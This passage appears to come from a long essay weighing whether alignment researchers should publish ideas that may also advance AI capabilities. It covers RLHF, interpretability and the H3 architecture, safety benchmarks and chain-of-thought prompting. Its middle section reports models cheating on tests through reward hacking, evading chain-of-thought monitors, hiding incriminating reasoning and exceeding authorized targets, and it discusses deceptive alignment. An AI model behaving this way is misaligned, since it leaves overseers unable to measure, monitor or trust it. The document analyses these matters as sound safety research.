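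Plans to have AI systems do alignment research make further assumptions about capabilities. Using an assistant to help a human researcher find papers and write code requires no special assumptions, because such tools already exist. A system that solves the alignment problem mostly by itself has to be good enough at alignment research to be useful, but not so good at other things, such as deceiving its supervisors, that it is dangerous.

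It isn't clear that developers can build such a system. A program that has learned only chess can play as well as a general language model while being far less capable at everything else. But nobody knows how to train a similarly narrow program for alignment research, so most plans start with a general model that can reason about almost anything. A narrower system seems more feasible if alignment is mostly engineering, with clear tests of success, than if it requires philosophy, such as working out what human values are. Developers can have a human evaluate all the system's ideas, but this is slow, and alignment researchers already struggle to evaluate each other's ideas.

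Someone choosing between these plans has to guess which abilities will arrive together and in what order. A developer with detailed results from its own training runs is much better placed to guess than an outsider.

### Whether to wait for better systems

Researchers who prioritize theory hope for results that apply to any sufficiently capable mind. They need few details of present systems, so secrecy about capabilities hinders them little. They also want to start early, because new concepts can take years to develop and adding staff can't speed this up much.

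But a correct theory may describe machines that nobody builds. In the 2010s, researchers worried about systems that would take instructions too literally, but the chatbots that developers went on to build learned from human text and followed plain English rather well. Byrnes may be right that the old worry will become relevant again, but the theory alone can't show this. One reader who strongly agreed with his case for early work added that alignment research would eventually have stalled if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for 50 years, though the reader thought the field was still very far from that point.

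Researchers who study current systems can test their ideas and find out fairly quickly which ones are wrong. To do this, they need to know a lot about how the systems perform and how they are built, so they have the most to lose if capabilities cannot be discussed openly. However, their results may not carry over to future systems.

Byrnes supports this objection with made-up numbers. Suppose someone asks a model for a difficult mathematical proof. With random parameters, its chance of producing a correct one would be 10⁻⁵⁰. That chance might rise to 0.1% after the model learns to predict human text, 1% after training on human or AI ratings, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Learning from text accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in this improvement. So the model's abilities come almost entirely from imitating people, and Byrnes thinks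 its mostly decent behaviour comes from imitation too.

Byrnes expects AGI to learn through reward, without any such imitation. Its good behaviour in tests would then be poor evidence about its intentions, since pretending to be nice is often a good way to get what one wants. He fears that training language models more heavily for success may give them the same problem. A researcher who works on current systems could reply that language models may well reach AGI first, in which case studying them now is the best preparation. The two would disagree about the value of the experiments largely because they expect future capabilities to come from different sources.

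In *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023), Byrnes proposes dividing safety work by when it can be done. He uses "endgame safety" for work that people can't do until just before, or even after, they have powerful AGI algorithms. For example, nobody can check what a bug in a line of an AGI's code would do until somebody has written the code. He thinks everyone accepts that there will be such work, but he objects to hurrying the endgame in order to start on it, and to leaving all safety work until then.

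He thinks hurrying toward the endgame makes no sense, because it will come anyway and researchers can use the years before it. Leaving all the work until then is also a mistake. Researchers will know more about AGI by that point, but they will be desperately short of time, with less careful developers close behind. The researchers might discover that the whole design is wrong and have no chance to start again.

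Byrnes won't discuss some aspects of how he thinks AGI will work, because he thinks his opinions are either wrong or likely to speed it up. When other alignment researchers object that his answers would help them, he says that they are trying to do endgame safety now and should find something else to do. In his example, he knows a secret, X, that would let a colleague discover an alignment idea, Y. He expects somebody else to publish X sooner or later, and the colleague can discover Y then. If a company discovers X and keeps it secret, its own safety team can look for Y. Until then, researchers can work on the many problems that don't require X, and plan for each way AGI might work.

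Researchers would then have to find Y in the period when, by Byrnes's own account, they will have the least time. If Y takes five years to develop and X becomes public two years before AGI, Y comes too late. Byrnes can answer that publishing X early might also bring AGI closer, leaving the colleague no extra time. But people who haven't heard X may not know which other problems are worth working on, and might spend the intervening years on one that X would have shown to be irrelevant. They could plan for every answer they can think of, but that helps only if the right one is among them.

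### Christiano and Habryka on language-model agents

A 2023 exchange shows how a disagreement about safety can turn out to be about capabilities. Paul Christiano argued that the evaluation team that later became METR should publish more about what language-model agents could do. A language-model agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act over many steps, for example by running code and reading the results. Christiano favored publishing partly because he thought such agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed with that claim but still thought publishing was good overall.

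Christiano pictured agents that worked in steps people could understand. An agent asked to organize a conference might write a plan, list venues, compare prices and draft an email. At each step the underlying model would do roughly what it predicted a sensible person would do, so it would avoid steps that people would find unacceptable. Nobody would have to train it on a measurable final result, such as the cost of the conference, so it would be unlikely to learn tricks for improving that number. He thought such agents might become about as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared.

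Habryka thought that developers would get better agents by training the whole system on results, probably in complicated game-like environments. An agent trained this way to organize conferences would learn whatever got a high score, and more of its planning would happen inside the model, where nobody could read it. He expected the written chain of thought to become a less faithful guide to what the model was doing. He guessed that training on results would help a lot, though he wasn't very confident. Christiano guessed that it would make at most a marginal difference.

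They agreed on much of the safety question. Christiano traced fears of an AI takeover mainly to the large-scale training of systems whose workings nobody understands. Habryka thought training on results was one of the worst ways to build agents if people wanted to align them. If either had changed his mind about which kind of agent would work best, he would have had good reason to reconsider how safe agents would be. So the bets they discussed were about capabilities, such as whether models would gain more and more from reasoning step by step.

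Some disagreement about safety would have remained. For example, Christiano thought developers could safely use reinforcement learning if an overseer judged each proposed action rather than its results, but another participant doubted this. They found their main point of difference within a few comments because both were willing to say how they expected developers to build more capable systems, a subject some LessWrong users avoid.

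### What happened to the predictions

In 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train these models largely by rewarding correct results, and the models can solve problems that earlier ones could not. This development was much closer to Habryka's forecast than to Christiano's. But Christiano had also predicted that models trained this way would still reason in steps that people could at least superficially follow, and at first they did. He also correctly predicted that writing out the steps would keep making models more capable.

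OpenAI was already catching reward hacking in 2025 by reading models' chains of thought. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counted exploiting faults in the test and using methods the task forbade as cheating. The wording of the tasks can affect how often models cheat.

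Cheating is misaligned behaviour, and Sol did so much of it that METR couldn't say how capable the model was. METR normally estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a huge margin of error. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

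Christiano's expectation about reward hacking looks mistaken. "Serious" and "useful" are vague enough to leave room for argument, but METR didn't think that Sol could fully automate AI research, so reward hacking had become a real problem well before models could do everything people can. However, his prediction was about agents that developers assembled from understandable steps. The industry mostly built something else, so his claim that such agents would be safer was never properly tested.

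Habryka's prediction about legible reasoning took longer to come true. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) reported that models usually failed when told to reason in a particular way, for example to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". This was reassuring because it suggested that models would also struggle to disguise their reasoning from a monitor. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions 0.3% of the time when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026), the same study found that reinforcement learning on checkable problems made models more than ten times worse at controlling their reasoning.

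Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, and noted that most of the evidence of evasion came from tests in which people had asked for it.

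Astra's design may be part of the reason. OpenAI used recurrent depth, in which information from a later layer returns to an earlier one without the model writing anything down. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (2026) explains that a model that runs through its 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200, so it can do more reasoning before it has to write. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the number of steps was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to the design. Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

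Researchers outside OpenAI learned about this change from a press report a few days before the release. Until then it was improvement knowledge to them, and someone designing monitors on the assumption that models have to write down long reasoning would have wanted to know much earlier.

By November, OpenAI expected models to become harder to monitor as they grew more intelligent. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models could do more reasoning without writing it down if they were better at predicting text or had certain design changes. It also found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, whereas the March study had found a decrease. Both findings may be correct, since "reinforcement learning" covers many ways of training, but a researcher would need to know how the next model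 is built to tell which finding applies to it.

OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour. Another test measured whether a model would go beyond its authorized target when a task was difficult or impossible. OpenAI says Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did.

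These results are good news if Astra is better aligned, but a model that reveals less in its chain of thought could also attract fewer flags without behaving better, at least where the monitor relies on that text. The test of authorized targets is less open to this doubt because it measures what the model does, although a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. METR had raised this problem in June, before Astra came out. It was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice anything worse. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It added that ordinary testing before a release can't rule this out, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

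## Whether alignment insights can be kept apart from capability insights

Silence would do much less harm if researchers could publish insights that help alignment and hold back only those that make systems more capable. But Nate Soares of MIRI thinks most useful alignment insights would do both, and that capabilities would benefit first.

### Soares's argument

Nobody knows in detail how a trained language model arrives at its answers. Soares argued in 2023 that researchers who set out to fix this will cause a new problem. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

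1. To aim an AI system properly, researchers need to understand how it works inside.
2. Inside, they will find a tangle of hacks and coincidences.
3. Untangling it enough to aim the system also shows how to make the system more capable.
4. Ways to improve the system will be easier to see than ways to aim it, so the first big gains will be in capabilities.
5. Someone nearby will use those gains, and alignment will stay behind until a system is too capable to control.

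His reason for the third step is that a tangled system is presumably inefficient and error-prone, with parts that sometimes work against each other, so a tidier version would reach accurate conclusions faster. Similarly, a programmer who works out why an old payroll program pays a few people twice has usually also noticed several reasons why it is slow.

The other steps are less secure. He mostly takes the first for granted, although some researchers hope to make substantial progress by training and testing systems without understanding their internals. The second is an expectation, which he supports by comparing AI systems with bureaucracies, old software and the human eye, all of which look well designed until someone examines the details. The fourth is a guess, as he acknowledges.

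The decision to publish depends most on the fourth step. If the big alignment gains came first, researchers could publish them and accept that capabilities would progress somewhat faster.

This step is weakened by Soares's own belief that the fastest route to more powerful systems is probably to keep training enormous networks on enormous amounts of data, which teaches developers little about how the networks work. If so, a better understanding might help alignment more than capabilities, since on his view only alignment researchers need it to make progress. Soares could reply that developers would still use that understanding if it gave them a faster route.

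A participant in a LessWrong discussion goes further than Soares and says that effective alignment research is capabilities research almost by definition, because being able to steer a powerful system is itself a powerful capability. For example, to test whether a system keeps its goals as it rewrites itself, a researcher could let one improve itself in a small closed world. Any self-improvement technique that worked would also be useful to someone who didn't care about preserving the goals. Leaving out a few details probably wouldn't make such an experiment safe to publish. But the general claim uses the word "capability" too broadly. A chatbot that follows instructions better is more useful, but it isn't necessarily better at designing a virus.

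### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

MIRI had worried about this for years. In a 2018 statement explaining why MIRI would stop publishing most of its research, Nate Soares compared two ways an alignment insight could turn out.

An alignment insight that doesn't advance capabilities might resemble interval arithmetic. Computers store most numbers only approximately, and the small errors can build up without the user noticing. In interval arithmetic, a program works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. For the square root of a number between 2 and 2.1, it returns the bounds 1.41 and 1.45, so the user knows how wrong the answer could be. The rules took careful thought to work out, but they don't make any calculation faster, so they don't help a company that wants to train neural networks more cheaply. MIRI would want to spread an insight like this as widely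 as possible so that developers would adopt it.

Or it might resemble probability theory. Probability theory alone can't sort pictures of cats, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. But it was central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use it to think about their algorithms. In this case, MIRI was much less sure that publishing would do good.

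Researchers can check part of the difference straight away by applying a new method to a model, keeping the data and computing power fixed, and measuring both safety and general ability. If the model gets better at refusing dangerous requests and no better at mathematics, the method looks like interval arithmetic so far. But this test catches only direct effects, and the effect of probability theory on machine learning was very indirect. To detect an effect like that, researchers would need to know whether other people later used the idea to design better systems and whether those people would have managed without it, and they can't know either before they publish.

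A better warning sign might be that an insight explains why some systems learn better than others. A theory of learning does this, unlike a method for checking finished answers, and it would give people ideas about what to build. Unfortunately, Soares was hoping for that sort of deep theory. He wrote that it is very hard to know what ideas will follow five or ten years after an insight, so he preferred to treat work close to alignment as possibly relevant to capabilities until someone shows that it is harmless.

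His worry depends on how much time is left. If present methods are close to producing AGI, a deep new theory won't have time to change how developers build systems, and most of its effect will come from helping to align the systems they already have. Expecting AGI in two years rather than 30 is therefore an additional reason to publish theoretical work.

### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind InstructGPT, came partly out of alignment research and then became central to commercial chatbots. Paul Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. He thought something like it was the simplest plausible way to align AI. He expected the basic version to have problems once people could no longer judge the consequences of a system's actions, but he wanted it working so that researchers could build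 and test improvements, such as having AI systems debate before a human judge.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defends RLHF research. He guesses that his part in RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He thinks training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their business.

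Oliver Habryka thought this badly underestimated the effect. He said that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment and that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano gave more credit to the convenient chat interface and to progress in the underlying models that the public hadn't noticed yet.

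Their estimates were closer than this suggests. Habryka was counting all investment in AI in 2023, which he put at $200–500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano readily accepted that, and thought the release of ChatGPT had probably brought AGI one to four weeks closer. Habryka's figure was eight to 16 weeks, or four to eight weeks for RLHF alone if it accounts for half of the effect. But these are guesses about what would have happened without ChatGPT, and nobody can check them.

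They also had some evidence about RLHF itself. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the successor was only modestly better. Then Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which became notorious for its aggressive behaviour. Habryka called Sydney economically unviable and took this as a sign of how much RLHF mattered, relying on an outside commentator's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another participant thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in a way that older models trained without RLHF didn't.

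One commenter suggested that RLHF may improve a model's good answers only modestly but do more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones, which matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot. This would explain both observations.

If this is right, RLHF sped up AI in a way that neither of MIRI's analogies covers. It made existing models behave well enough to sell, and their success attracted money for building better ones. This would have happened even if RLHF had taught no one how to build a smarter model. Even an insight like interval arithmetic could have this effect if customers were waiting for a reliable product. OpenAI could not have published the part of RLHF that helps alignment and withheld the part that helps sales, because they are the same technique.

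A critic responded to Christiano's defence by arguing that his work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that people have to weigh any harm against the benefits. Starting early let alignment researchers move on to harder problems sooner. But Christiano admits that this benefit was smaller than he had hoped, because most of the follow-up techniques didn't work well on models like GPT-3. He had expected some of them to work on models roughly 100 times smaller than they turned out to need.

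### Induction heads and the architectures that followed

Interpretability is the best test of Soares's argument because it aims to find out how models work inside. Critics of interpretability often cite induction heads, the parts of a Transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. If a story mentions "Captain Okafor" and the word "Captain" comes up again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Okafor" next. Researchers at Anthropic argued that this kind of copying accounts for most of a Transformer's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

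Other researchers were trying to replace attention, the mechanism Transformers use to look back at earlier text. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so ten times as much text takes about 100 times as much computation. State space models keep a running summary of the text, and their computation grows only slightly faster than the text's length. But they were worse at language, and it wasn't clear why.

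Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the Anthropic work to compare state space models with attention. They gave small models a string of 30 tokens in which a special marker appeared twice, and asked for the token that had followed the marker the first time. A model with attention was right every time. Two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%, where guessing would give 5%. The state space models also did worse in a related test of recalling which number went with which letter.

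The team concluded that state space models could neither remember what came after a particular event nor compare tokens in different places. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One part of H3 records the last few tokens, and another stores information over the whole text. The layer compares tokens by multiplying the outputs of these parts by other signals from the text. H3 scored 100% on the marker test and 99.8% on the other test.

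H3 also predicted real text better than the older state space models did. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. At about 125 million parameters, the older models had perplexities of 24.9 and 24.0, H3 had 21.0, and a Transformer had 20.6. A version of H3 that kept two attention layers beat the Transformer with 19.6.

This is very close to what Soares described. Researchers worked out how one system works, and others used the finding to see what a rival design was missing. But the same results suggest the benefit was limited. When the team added two attention layers to one of the older state space models, its perplexity fell to 19.8, almost as low as the H3 version's. Most of the H3 version's gain came from putting back some attention, which required no interpretability. The faster training reported in the paper also came mainly from better use of computer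 chips.

Hyena, a 2023 architecture, built on H3 and also drew on the induction-heads work. *Zoology* (2023), a paper on improving recall in efficient language models, cites all three.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a LessWrong post about H3, presents it as a real example of a previously mostly theoretical worry. One commenter replied that earlier capabilities papers had also credited interpretability but that, as far as they knew, none of those advances had lasted as models grew. The reply was written too soon after H3 to be much evidence about H3 itself. The commenter added that when so few advances last, each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could have a very large effect.

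Another participant thought interpretability was doing more harm than good. They could name only one new alignment method it had produced, which steers a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal numbers. They had seen many more attempts to use interpretability for capabilities. Others suggested a couple more alignment methods. The critic attributed the imbalance to Anthropic's attempt to understand Transformers in general, saying that general understanding mostly helps capabilities because they are easier to improve. They recommended studying how models represent values and goals instead.

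Researchers who follow this advice can partly separate alignment insights from capability insights by choosing what to study before anyone has an insight to hide. But narrow research will miss problems that nobody has thought to look for. Learning how a model represents its goals may also require general tools, which a capabilities researcher could use to find faults in any model.

### What safety benchmarks measure

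We need more than a few cases to know how often alignment and capabilities overlap. *Safetywashing*, by Richard Ren and colleagues, gives a broader view by comparing safety benchmarks with general ones.

The team collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the tests on the same scale and found the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of scores that varied most from model to model. It captured about 71% of the variation, and the team used it as each model's capabilities score. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, −100% means the reverse order, and 0% means no relationship. The general tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and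 the team treated correlations below 40% as low.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
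| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less social stereotyping | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

In one study, about half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capabilities, and plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would. People make similar arguments for studying all kinds of attacks on AI systems. But resistance to one older kind of attack, a set of deliberately tricky language questions, had a correlation of 81.5% with capabilities, while resistance to jailbreaks correlated negatively with them.

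A better measure can sometimes separate alignment insights from capability insights. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time, while a second assigns 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The first model scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and the second scores 0.1 × 1² = 0.10. Lower is better, so the overconfident model gets the better score because it is more accurate. The team found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, while a measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation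 of 20.1%.

But these correlations don't directly address Soares's worry that alignment research will make models more capable. They show whether more capable models get better safety scores, and a benchmark could track capabilities closely even if no safety researcher had ever helped a capabilities researcher. The team also left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, so the study doesn't cover the research Soares had most in mind. And a high score on a test of moral knowledge isn't the kind of alignment he is after. He points out that a model can answer moral questions well by predicting what people want to hear.

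The low and negative correlations are more useful here because they show that some safety problems don't go away as models improve, which gives researchers something to work on. When *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presented the findings to LessWrong readers, one reader objected that the paper's diagram of its method mentions a "slope" that the method section never explains. This matters because a correlation between rankings ignores the size of the differences. If three models score 80.1, 80.2 and 80.3 on a safety test, in order of capability, the correlation is perfect, but the improvement is so small that a company could hardly advertise it.

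Later studies found weaker links between safety and general ability when they measured models' behavior rather than their knowledge. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to use dangerous abilities, reports a correlation of about 0.10. It measured general ability by Chatbot Arena rating, which is based on people's votes for the answers they prefer. *Safetywashing* had used the same leaderboard as an alignment benchmark.

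*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about all these numbers. It tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. Two of the benchmarks appeared negatively correlated across seven models (−0.64), but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. The three benchmarks that covered the most models also ranked the models differently, so a low correlation with capabilities doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety in general.

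### Whether capabilities researchers would use alignment results

Even if an alignment insight could improve capabilities, capabilities researchers might have no use for it. Soares admitted in 2018 that people in machine learning weren't using logical induction, one of MIRI's best-known results, which describes how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements. The advances that mattered most for language models came from outside alignment research, including transformers, which language researchers at Google developed, and the idea of pretraining them on large amounts of text.

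A participant in the discussion of H3 argued more generally that an insight useful for both alignment and capabilities may help alignment more, although people often assume the opposite because capabilities are easier to improve. Suppose developers already know 50 ways to make a model more capable, and nobody knows a good way to make one honest. An insight that provides one more way to improve capabilities and the first way to ensure honesty would help alignment far more. The argument fails if the insight removes an obstacle that was limiting all 50. It also weakens if developers start to run out of ideas or can't afford to try them. Habryka and others have suggested that trial and error will become too expensive as models grow, which would give developers more reason to look to interpretability for ideas.

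Soares guessed in 2023 that interpretability was not close to producing insights that would significantly improve capabilities. He thought it was important for the field to grow, and that closing it would get in the way. He cared much more about getting people to stop publishing direct capabilities research. But he expected that if interpretability ever became good enough to make a real difference to alignment, it would produce serious capabilities improvements first, and that researchers would need to start working in private before that happened.

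Interpretability's small effect on capabilities so far doesn't count much against Soares, because he expected it, as would someone who thinks alignment and capability insights can be kept apart. The two views differ on what would happen if interpretability began to solve important alignment problems. Soares would be wrong that capability gains come first if researchers could reliably detect a model's hidden goals before developers could use the same methods to build better models. If the better models did come first, the research behind them might already be public by the time he was proved right.

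## Weighing the harm of sharing against the harm of silence

Silence about capabilities slows alignment research, and it may also slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how large each effect is. Nobody can measure either one directly, but people on both sides have tried to estimate them, and much of their disagreement is about a few rough numbers.

### Leake's case for silence

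Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, argued in 2024 that people should stop publishing almost all ideas about AI. In her view, an idea should be published only if it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, because alignment researchers need to finish first.

She thinks few ideas pass this test. Capabilities research has far more people and money than alignment research, so most people who can use a published idea will use it to build more capable systems. Alignment is also the harder problem, because building an aligned superintelligence takes more work than building one without that requirement. An idea that gets capabilities researchers most of the way to their goal may still leave alignment researchers with years of work.

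Leake also suspects that alignment researchers need other people's ideas less than capabilities researchers do. If clear thinking makes people more likely to worry about alignment, those who worry will already have worked out more of what they need, and a published idea will mostly teach capabilities researchers. One critic agreed that alignment researchers may be more competent than the average capabilities researcher, but doubted that they are more competent than the staff of the leading AI companies, whose use of an idea matters most.

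She applies the test to published ideas too. Like Bostrom, who calls this an attention hazard, she thinks that pointing people to a neglected paper can do harm, because some published ideas are much less widely known than others. She would avoid doing so even if the effect were tiny, because the overall danger depends on many small contributions.

Another supporter of secrecy makes a point that strengthens her case. A researcher who keeps an idea private can still publish it later, but nobody can take back an idea once it is public. Someone who isn't sure whether an idea is dangerous therefore has a reason to wait.

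Leake accepts that alignment research is harder when researchers can't discuss it publicly. But she would rather they had more time than more discussion, because much of the work has to be done in sequence. She would like trusted researchers to share ideas privately, but in 2024 she saw no infrastructure for that, so she advised people to keep their ideas to themselves. If they found this too difficult, she suggested they do something else, such as play a computer game. She makes exceptions for writing that helps people reason better or persuades capabilities researchers to stop. In reply to a reader, she added research on what goals an AI should have, rather than how to make it adopt them, though she thought even some of that could backfire.

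### Partial solutions that look complete

An idea could easily pass Leake's test and still be dangerous to publish, even if it made no system more capable. Suppose someone works out how to specify a goal that would be good for people if an AI pursued it, but not how to make sure the AI adopts it. The AI might act as if it had the goal during training and then pursue something else, which researchers call deceptive alignment. A company that doesn't believe in deceptive alignment might read the work, conclude that the problem is solved, and build a system it would otherwise have been afraid to build.

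The researcher who raised this worry was arguing with another who found it hard to apply to the real world. The second researcher pointed out that whoever publishes a partial solution can describe its flaws. But that won't help much if readers think the flaws are imaginary. A better reply was that most developers will build powerful AI with or without a solution, so a flawed one rarely changes their minds. The first researcher mostly accepted this, but still worried that companies would agree they need a robust solution eventually and keep deciding that the current system isn't dangerous enough to require one.

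The second researcher also objected that someone who hides every partial solution is betting on finding the whole solution alone, without collaborators or critics. The two ended up with fairly similar views. Even the more worried one expected sharing to be best in most cases, and thought he would always show real progress to somebody. He added that people who expect disaster by default have a reason to share more, since they are hoping for a lucky breakthrough and sharing makes one more likely.

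Published safety methods could also change which company is ahead. *technical ai safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that cautious companies will adopt more outside standards than reckless ones. If a new standard added a month of testing to every release, a cautious company might follow it and lose its lead to a reckless one that ignored it. This is a good reason to make safety methods less burdensome or to require every company to use them, but a weaker reason to keep them secret, because the cautious company would then lose whatever protection the tests gave.

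### What the same numbers imply about rediscovery

Leake's critics agree that there are many more capabilities researchers, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that with so many people looking, somebody has probably already found the idea.

Suppose 1,000 people work on capabilities and 100 on alignment, and each has a 0.5% chance of thinking of a particular idea within a year. The chance that nobody in capabilities thinks of it is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, while the chance that nobody in alignment does is about 61%. So after a year, at least one capabilities researcher almost certainly has the idea, but probably no alignment researcher does. Publishing it would then help alignment more than capabilities, even though ten times as many capabilities researchers could read it.

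This calculation has two weak points. It assumes that everyone is equally likely to have the idea, which fails if the idea comes from something that mainly alignment researchers study, such as how a model represents its goals. It also shows only that someone working on capabilities has the idea. If that person works for a company that keeps it secret, publishing will still reveal it to all the company's rivals.

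Another participant in the discussion of Leake's post compared the number of researchers in alignment and capabilities. If capabilities has ten times as many, moving every alignment researcher to capabilities full time would increase its workforce by only 10%. Alignment researchers who help capabilities by accident should add much less than that, while silence could easily halve the speed of alignment research.

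In the earlier example, alignment needs ten more years and dangerous systems are six years away. Suppose that publishing alignment research makes capabilities progress 1% faster. Silence would then delay the dangerous systems by about three weeks. If it halved the speed of alignment research, it would delay the solution by ten years. Even if it slowed alignment research by only 1%, it would delay the solution by more than a month, so silence would still do more harm than good.

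A defender of Leake's view replied that alignment researchers can have an effect out of proportion to their numbers, and gave the commercial success of RLHF as an example. The participant who had made the comparison doubted this, because for it to be true in general, people trying to make AI safe would have to be better at making it capable and profitable than the people trying to do that. He thought some people worried about safety probably had sped up AI a lot, but by working directly on capabilities.

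Leake answered that alignment researchers' ideas need only be reasonably good for silence to be worthwhile. This is correct if their published work does little for alignment, because even a 0.1% boost to capabilities would then outweigh the benefit. One of her critics thought they disagreed mainly about how useful that work is. He believed that current alignment research is useful, but admitted that he would want people to stop publishing it, and perhaps stop doing it, if he thought it was just capabilities research under another name. Someone who agrees with Leake about the numbers of researchers but thinks better of their work can therefore reject her conclusion.

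A three-week delay is useful only if people use the extra time well, and alignment researchers who can't read each other's work will get less done during the delay.

### The case of chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step, for example by showing it a few worked solutions. It is a useful test of these arguments because it made models better at multi-step problems, and because an alignment company reportedly kept it secret.

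OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020. The writer Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a long list of links, lists several discoveries from that year. Users of the message board 4chan got GPT-3 to do arithmetic in steps by having it play a fictional character. A social media user called kleptid posted examples on 17 July. Another user, blixt, found that it helped to have GPT-3 add its own "internal monologue" in parentheses. Academic papers followed in 2021, including one by Nye and colleagues on letting models use a "scratchpad" for intermediate steps. In early 2022, a paper by Wei and colleagues made "chain of thought" the usual name.

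Paul Christiano gives a similar account. He says people independently discovered the technique several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI staff had discussed it before training the model.

A participant in a LessWrong discussion wrote that Conjecture kept chain-of-thought prompting secret for a month or two while several other people came up with it. The remark was made in passing, without a date or a source, so it doesn't establish that this happened, but it is at least plausible. Conjecture started in late 2021, not long before the paper by Wei and colleagues, and its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) gives information that brings AGI closer as an example of an infohazard. If the story is true, Conjecture's silence probably delayed nothing, because people outside the company had already been posting the idea online for more than a year.

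That makes the example look like evidence against secrecy, but it also supports Leake's point that being public is a matter of degree. About a year and a half passed between the posts of July 2020 and the paper that made the technique famous. A clear write-up with good experiments in that time might have brought the technique into general use months earlier.

Christiano thinks the technique spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and because it didn't yet work very well. If so, an earlier paper would have made little difference. But it could have made a large difference if the main obstacle was that nobody influential read 4chan. The dates alone don't show which explanation is right.

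Chain-of-thought prompting was also an unusually easy idea to find. The participant who told the Conjecture story said any schoolteacher could have suggested it. Ideas that require a rare combination of skills or an expensive experiment may take much longer to rediscover. Chain-of-thought prompting later helped alignment too, because monitors could read the written reasoning.

### Estimating counterfactual acceleration

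Counterfactual acceleration is how much earlier an advance arrives because someone shared an idea, compared with when it would have arrived anyway. A rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

expected acceleration = (chance the idea works) × (chance nobody else has it) × (time until somebody rediscovers it)

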